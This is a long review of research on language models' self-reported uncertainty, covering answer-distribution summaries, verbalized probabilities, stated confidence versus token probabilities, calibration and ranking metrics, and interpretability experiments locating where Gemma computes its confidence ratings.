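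| Summary | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably Canberra, possibly Sydney | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Canberra | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The last summary mentions both of the model's real answers but does worse than naming Canberra alone, because it adds a city the model would never name and makes the three sound about equally likely.

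The actual scores fall within a narrow range, probably because many hidden words, such as "capital", are easy to guess from any sensible summary. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a score means little without others to compare it with.

### Checking the metric

Kirchhof and colleagues had another model read sets of 50 answers and write good summaries of them, along with bad ones that changed key facts. The metric rated the good summary better in 98.8% of pairs, and in 93.2% of pairs when the worse summary was accurate but left out some possibilities and details. A language model asked to rate the summaries did almost as well on the first test (98.3%) but no better than chance on the second (47.3%).

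The metric is less sensitive to how likely each answer is. It scored summaries with percentages higher than summaries that only joined the options with "or" in 80% of pairs, and it scored summaries with phrases such as "most likely" higher in 73%.

They also showed people ten answers to a trivia question and asked which of two summaries described the answers better. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the metric's agreement with the majority was 0.69, close to the 0.72 between individual raters. Agreement was much lower when the choice was between a single answer and a summary written after reasoning (0.33 for the metric and 0.45 between raters). The main experiment relies on this kind of comparison. Averaging over thousands of questions removes random errors, but not a systematic preference for one kind of summary.

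### Asking directly and sampling first

In the main experiment, each model summarized its possible answers in one of three ways: directly on request, after reasoning about the possibilities, or from 10 or 20 of its own sampled answers. The baseline was the model's ordinary answer under greedy decoding, with no mention of alternatives. The table gives scores in thousandths for five of the models. The second column shows how often all of a model's sampled answers agreed.

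| Model | Answers agree | One answer | Direct request | Reasoning first | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7% | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |

Summarizing 20 samples scored better than giving a single answer for every model except the smallest. Asking directly or with reasoning usually made the score worse. Only three models improved by at most two thousandths, and all had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Using more samples helped a little. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5 72B's score (lower is better) fell from 84 with 10 samples to 82 with 40, and stayed there up to 100.

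A single answer is a strong baseline because it is a complete summary whenever the model would always answer the same way, as Qwen2.5 72B did on half the questions. This only partly explains the result. On SimpleQA, the hardest of the three collections, Qwen2.5 72B's answers agreed on only 18% of questions, yet a direct request still scored worse than a single answer (99 against 95, where lower is better). Using 20 samples lowered the score to 87.

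### What the summaries get wrong

To see where the summaries went wrong, Kirchhof and colleagues checked whether Qwen2.5 72B's sampled answers to each question contained one option or several, and did the same for the summary it wrote after reasoning. The summary contained several options although the sampled answers agreed for 36% of questions, and only one option although the answers varied for 7%.

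The summaries contained alternatives for 85% of the questions on which the model's answers varied and 67% of those on which its answers agreed. The model could produce this small difference by judging which questions are hard, without any information about its own answers. Within SimpleQA, the difference disappeared, at about 88% and 91% respectively.

When asked the year of the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition, the model answered 1988 in all ten published samples, but its summary added that 1986 was possible. Summaries that were right to express uncertainty could also list the wrong options. For the founding date of Valdivia, a town in Colombia, the summary offered two dates in 1679, but the ten published samples ranged from 1616 to 1886 and none was in 1679.

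The wording of the prompt may partly explain the errors. The instruction was to "summarize all possible answers to this question", which could mean the answers someone might reasonably defend rather than those the model would give. On that reading, a model that adds 1986 because some source might support that date has followed the instruction. The experiment shows that these prompts don't produce accurate self-reports, but asking for the model's own likely answers might work better.

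A language model judged that 74.1% of the summaries written after reasoning contained the correct answer, compared with 71.3% of the single answers. Listing more options makes it easier to include the correct one, but this also means that a summary can help the user even if it misdescribes the model's range of possible answers.

Models trained to reason did no better, although two of the four were not summarizing their own answers. Kirchhof and colleagues could not turn off reasoning in those two, QwQ-32B and a DeepSeek model, so they used answers sampled from Qwen2.5 32B, a related model. The other two, both Qwen3 models, are a fairer test. With reasoning, their summaries scored 96 and 104, against 93 and 103 for a single answer. But the sampled answers came from the same Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off, and reasoning could have changed which answers seemed likely.

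### Training a model to write the summaries

Kirchhof and colleagues also tried to teach Qwen3 8B to write these summaries without sampling first, a broader task than stating one confidence figure. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 example summaries, each based on sampled answers. After 20 passes through examples from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, its score on the training questions improved from 93 to 87. On new questions from the same collection, it improved only from 94 to 93, and on trivia questions it worsened from 95 to 98. Training the model to prefer these summaries to single answers did not help either.

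They conclude that the model memorized individual summaries and did not learn a general way to access its answer distribution. They tested only one fairly small model and one type of training, so the result doesn't show that the skill can't be taught. They suggest that a faster version of the metric could be used as a training reward, which would be a more direct way to try to teach it.

### What summarizing samples demonstrates

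A model that summarizes its own samples is describing text in its prompt, so it needs no privileged access to its output distribution. Sampling has already turned that distribution into a list of answers, which a person could also read and summarize. People who summarized Qwen2.5 72B's sampled answers scored 90, and the model scored 88 on the same questions.

The summary can still accurately describe what the model would answer, and users may not care how the model arrived at it. Drawing and summarizing 20 samples adds a modest delay, taking 4.5 seconds per question on average, compared with 1.6 for a single answer.

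Long reasoning might provide some of the same evidence. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that DeepSeek R1-32B was usually overconfident when it stated its confidence right after answering, but its stated confidence improved greatly when they forced it to reason at length before answering. They suggest that reasoning lets the model explore its possible answers, much as repeated sampling does. But alternatives in one chain of reasoning are not independent samples, because earlier ones can influence later ones. This could be why reasoning can help a model state a single confidence figure without helping it list its likely answers in the right proportions.

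### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Another method is to ask the model directly for the probabilities. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models for, say, five jokes about coffee, each with a probability. They mainly wanted more varied output, since post-trained models tend to tell the same joke every time.

They trace part of this sameness to the people whose preferences guide post-training. In 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had marked as equally correct, the raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. If the reward for a reply y is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, the ideal trained model gives equally good replies probabilities proportional to

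p_base(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β,

where β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the base model. This has the same effect as sampling whole replies from the base model at a temperature of 1/γ. If γ is 5 and the base model splits its probability 60/40 between two equally good jokes, the trained model splits it 88/12.

Zhang and colleagues argue that asking a model for one joke produces the most typical joke, but asking for several jokes with probabilities produces the most typical distribution, which should resemble what the model learned in pretraining. They tested this by asking Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten attempts, its stated probabilities were close (a KL divergence of 0.12) to how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. When asked for a single state, models kept repeating a few, such as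 California and Texas.

If this account is right, the model's stated probabilities should resemble the base model's distribution, not the much narrower one that its ordinary replies follow. Even if the model accurately reports how often people write about each US state, that doesn't prove it has read anything from its internal states, since a well-informed person would also know that people write about California more than Wyoming.

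The probabilities may also contribute little to the variety. Zhang and colleagues asked 40 questions with many correct answers and compared each answer's frequency in the responses with its frequency in training text. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the KL divergence between the two distributions fell from 15.9 when they asked for one answer at a time to 4.0 for a plain list and 3.6 for a list with probabilities. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for a list.

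In another test, models played people deciding how much to donate to charity, and a program selected each reply from several candidates. On average across nine models, the largest gap between the simulated and real cumulative distributions of donations was 0.42 with ordinary prompting. It was 0.27 when the program selected from five candidates using the models' stated probabilities, and 0.21 when the models decided how many candidates to write and the program selected without using the probabilities. The last two results are hard to compare because the number of candidates differed, but they provide no evidence that the stated probabilities helped.

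### Stated probabilities and actual frequencies

*Verbalized Sampling* also checks stated probabilities for countries and programming languages, but it again compares them with frequencies in a text corpus, as *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes. A test of self-knowledge has to compare the stated probabilities with how often the model gives each answer.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared a distribution of travel destinations, obtained with a single request, with the answers to repeated requests for one destination. The distribution included 34 or 35 destinations and had an entropy of about 4 bits, as varied as a choice among 16 equally likely places. The repeated requests produced nearly the same answer each time. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two results was 0.64 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.61 at a temperature of 1. This measure is 0 for identical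 distributions and at most 1 when measured in bits.

The paper interprets the repeated choices as the model's best guess and the stated distribution as its beliefs. Best guesses and beliefs can differ, but the mismatch between the choices and the stated distribution doesn't by itself show that the distribution reflects beliefs. The model could just have produced a plausible list of popular destinations.

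Researchers can check such numbers against surveys. Jang and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how Americans had answered 100 opinion questions. In one, GPT-4o answered each question 100 times, each time as a person with a different age, income and party. In the other, it stated the whole distribution of answers in one reply. The stated distributions were much closer to the real survey, with an average total variation distance of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the repeated answers. The results for stated distributions were statistically indistinguishable from those for verbalized sampling.

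These two figures also imply that GPT-4o's stated distributions were at least 0.46 − 0.22 = 0.24 away from its own pooled answers on average, because total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality. GPT-4o's statements were therefore a useful description of the public but a poor description of its own answers, though the request asked only about the public.

*Sample What You Say* reduces the mismatch between statements and behaviour from the other side, by training a model to sample from a distribution it can state. The reward for each sampled answer x is

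2 × (target probability of x − share of the other samples that gave x).

In this training, if a coin should land heads 25% of the time but 60% of the other samples are heads, another heads receives a reward of −0.7. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the training lowered the probability Qwen2.5 1.5B gave to heads from 67.8% to 4.1%, a large improvement but still about eight times the target. The prompts gave the target, so the model did not have to discover its own probabilities.

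A simpler way to make a stated distribution match the output is to have a program draw the final answer from it. If a model states 70% for Canberra and 30% for Sydney, the program will name Canberra 70% of the time. Because the statement determines the output, the match is guaranteed and isn't evidence of what the model would have answered by itself.

Newer models may state better probabilities without matching their own sampling frequencies more closely. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), which studies models that work together by sharing probabilities, compared stated probabilities with those estimated by repeated sampling. The sampled probabilities were better calibrated for GPT-4.1-mini, but the stated ones were better for the newer GPT-5.4-nano, because its sampled answers were more overconfident. GPT-5.4-nano's stated probabilities are therefore a better guide to whether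 its answers are right, but the difference in calibration shows that they don't simply reproduce its sampling frequencies.

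## Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

In most studies of self-reported uncertainty, researchers ask the model for a single number, its confidence in its answer. They often compare this number with a measure based on token probabilities or repeated sampling to see which better predicts whether the answer is correct. Their results disagree, partly because they calculated the token-based measure in different ways and used different prompts.

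### Early comparisons

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured confidence from token probabilities, mostly in base models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probability the largest models gave a letter roughly matched how often options given that probability were correct. For open questions, the researchers sampled an answer, showed it to the model as a proposed answer, and measured the probability of the token that stood for "True". This probability was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, but tended to stay near 50% without them.

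In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked post-trained models for a guess and the probability that it was correct. Many of the models did not return token probabilities, so the researchers instead sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer. On trivia questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for the share of samples. Most other models also had lower error when they stated a number, though Claude 1 had higher error on science questions (0.265 against 0.216).

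*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. With GPT-3.5, agreement among five sampled answers had an average AUROC of 0.73 across five sets of questions, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. On school mathematics, the figures were 0.93 and 0.55.

Both papers measured agreement among samples, so their conflict probably comes largely from differences in tasks and prompts, not from a difference between token probabilities and sampling. Xiong and colleagues had the model reason before it answered, and faulty reasoning often leads to different answers, which makes agreement informative. Tian and colleagues asked for facts without reasoning, and a post-trained model can repeat the same false answer ten times. The choice of measure also matters, because Tian and colleagues emphasized calibration, while the clearest gains from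 sampling in Xiong and colleagues' paper were in ranking.

### Good ranking with bad calibration, and the reverse

Suppose a model gives 20 answers, of which ten are right. It states 95% for nine right answers and one wrong one, and 90% for one right answer and nine wrong ones. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence in 81, and 18 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, which is very good. But only 10% of the answers at 90% confidence are right, so the ECE is

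½ × |0.95 − 0.90| + ½ × |0.90 − 0.10| = 0.425.

Someone who had checked enough of this model's past answers could read a stated "95%" as a 90% chance of being correct and a stated "90%" as a 10% chance, which would give them an excellent measure of confidence.

Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning. It stated 100% confidence for every answer and was right 93.6% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.064. But because every answer had the same stated confidence, its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance, and adjusting the scores could not help a user find the wrong answers.

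### How post-training distorts token probabilities

Pretraining rewards probabilities that match real frequencies, and later training stages often don't. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain this for direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on pairs of replies in which one was preferred. The method depends only on how much training has raised one reply's probability relative to the other's. Write r_A and r_B for the factors by which training multiplies the probabilities of replies A and B. For a single pair, the best fit satisfies

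ln(share preferring A / share preferring B) = β ln(r_A / r_B),

where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If 60% of raters prefer A and β is 0.1, the left side is 0.405, so r_A / r_B must be about 58. A model that began with even odds would end up giving A a probability of 98%. That figure is neither the share of raters who preferred A nor the chance that A is correct.

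Nakkiran and colleagues found the expected pattern in three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The version trained with direct preference optimization was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version trained only on example conversations were better calibrated.

The distorted probabilities can still contain useful information. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated on three tests, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely corrected its calibration on all three. Xie and colleagues found that further training Qwen3-4B on examples of correct answers lowered its average calibration error on seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034. The training examples covered the same seven tasks, so the improvement may not extend to other tasks.

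### Why stated numbers crowd together

Another problem with stated confidence is that models use very few numbers. Xiong and colleagues found that most values were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, and suggested that models imitate the way people talk about confidence. Dai and Wang (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. In *Beyond 0–100*, they asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and was right on 85% of those answers.

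Greedy decoding contributes to the crowding. If a model gives "95" a probability of 0.4 and "90" a probability of 0.35, greedy decoding always prints 95. But this explains only a small part of the crowding, because 88% of GPT-5.2's reports were still multiples of 5 at T = 1, compared with 94% under greedy decoding.

Dai and Wang attribute the crowding to how often round numbers appear in training text. Their tests with unusual scales support the idea that models habitually choose round numbers. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 permitted numbers are multiples of 5, yet they made up at least 58% of every model's reports. Qwen3-30B gave numbers clearly outside the permitted range 21% of the time.

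A scale from 0 to 20 reduced calibration error by 0.02 to 0.04 for each of the six models, and confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better. Each step on this scale is worth five percentage points, so it offers exactly the values that models already choose most often on the longer scale. Even so, GPT-5.2 spread its reports much more widely on the shorter scale, with an entropy of 2.85 bits instead of 1.48 on one set of questions. The crowding on the longer scale therefore hides some differences in confidence that the model can express.

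### Reading the probabilities behind the digits

Crowding also affects which method appears better. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used only eight confidence values for 872 reviews, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. A user who rejected the 23.6% of labels with the lowest confidence could reach 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% meant rejecting 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

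One way to score confidence is to plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected and measure the area under the curve. By convention, accuracy is 1 when all answers are rejected. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence. Its curve has two points, 0.8 with no answers rejected and 1 with all of them rejected. Joining these points with a straight line gives an area of 0.9, which credits the model with a gradual improvement that no confidence threshold could produce. A step that stays at 0.8 until all answers are rejected gives the correct area of 0.8.

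On average over four classification tasks, stated confidence scored higher than the probability of the label token when the curve was drawn with straight lines (0.758 against 0.723), but lower when it was drawn correctly, with steps (0.713 against 0.723). The same correction moved agreement among four samples from first to last of five methods. Stated confidence still had a higher AUROC than token probability (0.66 against 0.62), so the corrected curve doesn't settle which is better.

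Merdjanovska and colleagues then combined the two kinds of evidence by using the probabilities of the digits in the stated number. Their estimate is

Σ_d 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ_d d × P(units digit = d).

Suppose a model writes "95". For the tens digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2. For the units digit, it gave 5 a probability of 0.9 and 0 a probability of 0.1. The weighted averages are 88 for the tens and 4.5 for the units, so the estimate is 92.5. This is approximate because the units probabilities apply only when the tens digit is 9.

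On the film reviews, the method produced 630 different values instead of eight, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels. Across the four tasks, the area under the stepped curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but calibration error barely changed (0.235 to 0.234). The digits' probabilities therefore contain useful differences that the printed number leaves out. A user who sees only the text can't recover these differences from one reply, but averaging the numbers stated in four sampled replies worked about as well as the method.

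### The same answers with a different winner

Kim and Kang provide the clearest evidence that whether stated confidence or token probability performs better depends on the measurement. In the experiment described earlier, they computed the token probability of the same answers after different prompts and compared each score with the model's stated confidence. Five models and four question sets gave 20 comparisons.

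Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. For the same answers, the token score averaged 0.57 when the prompt was just the question and 0.76 when the prompt was the original request for a guess and a probability. Switching between these prompts changed which method did better in 8 of the 20 comparisons, counting only those in which both results were statistically clear. When the prompt asked only for a short guess and didn't mention probability, the token score averaged 0.72, slightly better than stated confidence.

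Calibration error also changed winners in 8 comparisons, for a different reason. As noted earlier, the average token score was about 0.15 after the question alone and 0.73 after the original prompt. Take 0.85 as a typical stated confidence and suppose, for simplicity, that every answer gets the same score. The calibration error is then just the distance from accuracy:

| Accuracy | Stated confidence (0.85) | Token score, question alone (0.15) | Token score, original prompt (0.73) |
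|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Stated confidence does better than one token score and worse than the other when accuracy is 0.7, but worse than both when accuracy is 0.3. In the second case, the lower token score looks best only because the model is usually wrong. A stricter rule for marking answers can also change the comparison. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with a reference answer, accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. This shifted the comparison by 0.18 in favour of the token score measured after the question alone, but by less than 0.01 for the one measured after the original prompt, where both stated confidence and the token score were already too high.

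The effect of the prompt was at least as large in four models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models, although three of the five followed the answer format so rarely that most of their replies were unusable. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) likewise found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrased questions than its base version. When the models chose among lettered options, first place in the ranking never changed, probably because both prompts then asked for a single letter.

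Under the original prompt, answers generated with that prompt also score 0.19 higher on average than answers the same model generated with another prompt. The original prompt is still the natural choice for testing a self-report, but the token score covers only one wording of the answer.

### Confidence in single words of a translation

Wording matters even more in translation, where a sentence usually has many correct versions. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tested Llama 3 70B and Aya 23 on translations from English into five languages, with errors marked by human annotators. The models rated their own translations in five ways. In one, they listed doubtful passages. In the other four, they rated either each word or each token, using either a number from 0 to 1 or a label from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The requests came in separate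 prompts that didn't mention who had written the translation.

The researchers compared these ratings with the probability of each token and the entropy at its position. They scored error detection with F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that were wrong with the share of wrong tokens that were flagged. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | F1, Aya 23 | F1, Llama 3 70B | ECE, Aya 23 | ECE, Llama 3 70B |
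|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Label for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

All the methods were poor at finding errors. Entropy had the lowest calibration error, but low calibration error was easy to achieve here. The random scores suggest that only about 5% of tokens were wrong, so a constant confidence of 95% would have been almost perfectly calibrated.

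Stated confidence and token probability were nearly uncorrelated. The highest average correlation was 0.16, for Llama's word numbers, and some token ratings had slightly negative correlations. Rounding probably weakened the correlations, since every stated number was a multiple of 0.1 and nearly all of Aya's were multiples of 0.2. But the correlations would also be low if the two measure different things. For example, a model can give three good synonyms a probability of about 0.33 each and still be right to rate the one it chose as "very certain".

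### What a mismatch means

These studies usually ask how likely an answer is to be correct, or how confident the model is in it, rather than how likely the model was to give it. The two can differ widely, especially after post-training, so a mismatch alone doesn't show that the model reported poorly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, often stated a confidence of 100, which was far too high as an estimate of correctness. But Dai and Wang used greedy decoding, which makes a model give nearly the same reply each time, so 100% would have been about right as a prediction that the model would repeat its answer.

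There is some evidence that stated confidence contains information that the token probability does not. Llama's word labels were better than its token probabilities at finding errors (0.17 against 0.12), and the correlation between the two was only 0.12. If the labels were just the token probabilities with added noise, they should not have been better. Part of this advantage may come from rating whole words, since Llama did worse when it rated single tokens.

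Stated confidence is also an imperfect measure of correctness. Kim and Kang inserted answers they had chosen themselves and had the models state only the probability. Correct reference answers received only 6 percentage points more confidence than plausible wrong ones. On trivia questions, confidence differed by 11 points between two accepted forms of the same correct answer. The form that received more confidence was the one the model would have used itself in 77% of cases, against 18% for the other form. Instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). Stated confidence therefore seems to depend partly on how familiar the wording is to the model, which is more closely related to the model's own probabilities than to whether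 the answer is true.

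## Where stated confidence is computed inside the model

Stated confidence follows token probabilities only loosely, so a model must draw on something else when it states its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues looked for this other source in Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model from Google, by altering its internal states while it rated its own answers to trivia questions.

Their rating prompt has a fixed layout. For the question about Australia's capital, it would contain the question, then "Answer: Canberra", a line break, instructions listing ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and "Confidence:". The answer colon is the last token before the answer, and the line break is the first after it. The confidence colon is the last token of the prompt, where the network computes the start of its rating. Gemma answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its ratings were fairly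 informative, with an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.12.

### When the estimate forms and what it is based on

On the just-in-time account, a model computes its confidence only when a prompt asks for it, working from the question and answer at the colon just before the rating. On the cached-retrieval account, the model evaluates its answer automatically, stores the result in its internal states near the end of the answer, and retrieves it when asked. The line break after the answer can separate these accounts because attention only reaches earlier tokens, so the state there can't depend on later instructions. If the rating depends on a confidence estimate at the line break, the model made that estimate before the request.

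The paper also uses a distinction from research on human decisions to examine what the estimate is based on. In a first-order account, confidence is read from the same signal that produced the answer, which in a language model is its token probabilities. In a second-order account, a further computation judges the answer using partly different information. A second-order estimate would help explain how Gemma could reject some of its own greedy answers in the error-correction experiments described earlier.

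### Altering the state after the answer

To steer the model, Kumaran and colleagues averaged Gemma's states over 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance", then subtracted one average from the other. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction reflects the rating rather than correctness. Adding a small multiple of this direction at the line break raised Gemma's later rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. Doing either at the next token had no effect.

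Patching tests whether a single state is enough to restore a rating. To remove information about the answer, the researchers replaced the input vectors of its tokens with averages from other questions, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. They then put back the original state at one position in one layer. Restoring the state at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none.

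Conversely, noising leaves the answer intact and replaces one state with an average over confident and unconfident trials, to test whether the rating depends on that state. Replacing the state at the line break only partly disrupted Gemma's ratings.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line-break state carries confidence itself or only information about the answer's content, from which the model judges its confidence later. They took the state from one question and inserted it into another, leaving the text unchanged. A state from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating of an answer that Gemma had rated highly, and a state from a high-confidence trial raised the rating of an answer it had rated low. Both shifts exceeded the change caused by swapping states between trials with similar ratings. If the state carried only facts about Canberra, for example, inserting it should not raise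 Gemma's confidence in an unrelated date.

The effects appeared in earlier layers at the line break than at the confidence colon:

| Intervention | Line break | Confidence colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest in layers 21–25 | Strongest in layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Partial recovery, peak at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery, after layer 30 |
| Noising | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 | Partial disruption, after layer 30 |
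| Swapping | Peak at layer 26 | Same pattern in later layers |

The nearly full recovery at the confidence colon is unsurprising, because the network computes the rating from that position. The order of the layers is more informative, because it suggests that an estimate forms at the line break and then moves to the colon.

Interventions like these can also disrupt a network in ways unrelated to confidence. The paper reports that the altered states stayed within the normal range, but its figures show that the stronger steering went slightly outside it. Equally large changes at the next token, the control position, did not change the ratings, which is better evidence that disruption does not explain the effect.

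### The path from answer to rating

Blocking attention shows more directly where the information travels. For this test, the researchers used a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and cut attention connections in 12 neighbouring layers at a time. Cutting attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, with the largest effect around layers 22–28. Cutting attention from the confidence colon to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect around layers 30–36. Cutting attention from the confidence colon to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control cut did.

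Information therefore passes from the answer tokens to the line break in layers 22–28, then to the confidence colon in layers 30–36. The remaining layers turn it into a rating. This leaves the network plenty of layers to express the estimate in words, which it would not have for a next-token distribution that forms near the final layer.

However, a good part of the answer's influence reaches the rating without passing through the line break. With the long prompt, hiding the line break from all later tokens changed 20% of the ratings, while hiding the whole answer from all later tokens changed 70%. When the answer was hidden from all later tokens except the line break, 40% changed.

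Some of that influence may pass through the instructions, which come after the line break and ask for a rating. The model could be evaluating the answer there. Cutting the confidence colon off from the question and answer rules out a fresh evaluation at the colon, but not at the tokens between the answer and the colon. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism in the settings they studied and accept that others may contribute. They have strong evidence that an estimate exists before the request, but weaker evidence that retrieving it is the dominant mechanism.

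### Token probabilities explain little of the rating

To test the first-order account, Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict Gemma's stated confidence from the probabilities of its answer tokens. They used six measures, which were the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the tokens' log-probabilities and the log-probabilities of the first and last tokens. A linear formula using all six explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Gemma's internal state at the line break, read in layer 40, explained a further 38%.

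Gemma's confidence ratings are unstable, so these percentages need a point of comparison. The ratings it gave when it first produced the answers explained only 40% of the variance in the later ones. Even by that standard, 10% is low. The comparison with the line break is also somewhat uneven, because a vector of several thousand numbers can hold many things that affect a rating, such as the topic or the type of answer, while the token measures are only six numbers.

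The six measures also describe only one wording of the answer. They leave out the entropy at each position and the probability of giving the same answer in other words, both of which a first-order account could use. The result shows that stated confidence isn't a simple readout of the answer's token probabilities, but it could still be more closely related to the answer distribution, which the paper did not measure.

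Steering, patching and noising the state at the answer colon affected stated confidence no more than the same interventions at the control position. In the last layer, the state at the answer colon directly produces the probabilities for the first token of the answer, so changing it should have changed the rating if stated confidence were a readout of those probabilities. A linear readout from the answer colon also explained only about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% from the line break.

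This null result covers only the start of the answer. Steering at the last answer token did change the rating, but Kumaran and colleagues set that position aside because its state mixes the answer's content with any judgement of it. For a one-word answer such as "Canberra", the network's input includes the complete answer at that token.

### Other models, and answers the model reads back

The main pattern at the line break held with a prompt asking for a number from 0 to 100, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, was a partial exception. Patching and swapping worked at the line break, but noising there had no effect. Information about confidence built up during the reasoning and could be read about as easily from the last reasoning token as from the line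 break, so the model probably had a second copy it could use when the line break was noised.

The paper presents confidence as something a model computes automatically while it answers, but the experiments measured a model reading an answer that a new prompt presented as its own earlier work. Gemma had produced its answers under a different prompt, with the confidence instructions first, so the experiments don't show whether the internal states were the same during the original answer. Showing a model its own earlier answer may also encourage it to evaluate that answer before it is asked for a rating. The experiments did not include small changes in wording, or instructions to sound confident or uncertain.

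### Turning the estimate into a high number

A model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated because its internal estimate is poor or because something goes wrong when the network expresses that estimate. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied the final position of the prompt in two models with 3 billion parameters. They replaced wrong answers that the models had rated highly with the correct ones. In some cases, the models' preference for high confidence ratings over low ones fell sharply, which means they had been more confident in the wrong answer than in the correct one. The researchers used these cases to find the components that favoured high ratings.

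The components that contributed most to the preference for high numbers were mostly in the middle and late layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, they were almost all feed-forward components in layers 24 to 35. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference in the two models. Largely the same components mattered for different sets of questions, which suggests that they push answers towards high numbers in general.

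Replacing the activity of the top ten components with an average lowered the calibration error of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.570 to 0.018 on one set of questions. This suggests that part of a model's overconfidence arises late, when the network converts an estimate into a number. It isn't evidence that the ratings became more informative, because giving every answer the same rating, at the right level, would produce an equally low error.

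### Confidence before the answer in multiple-choice questions

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reported a seemingly different result about the answer colon. They gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded two kinds of confidence. One was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant to improve calibration. The other was the confidence the model stated when a separate prompt showed it the question and its answer. The two correlated only moderately, at 0.32 to 0.43.

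In Gemma, the internal state at the answer colon explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in token-based confidence. Adding either kind of confidence to that state as a predictor barely improved predictions of the other. The paper concludes that both kinds of confidence capture only part of a richer internal representation.

The two papers seem to conflict. In one, the answer colon had no effect on stated confidence, while in the other it predicted stated confidence well. The difference is partly due to the task. A multiple-choice question lists the options before the answer colon, so the network can evaluate "Canberra" before choosing it, whereas an open trivia question gives it no answer to evaluate by that point. In the multiple-choice task, the last token of the question, before the options appeared, predicted neither kind of confidence, which supports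 this explanation.

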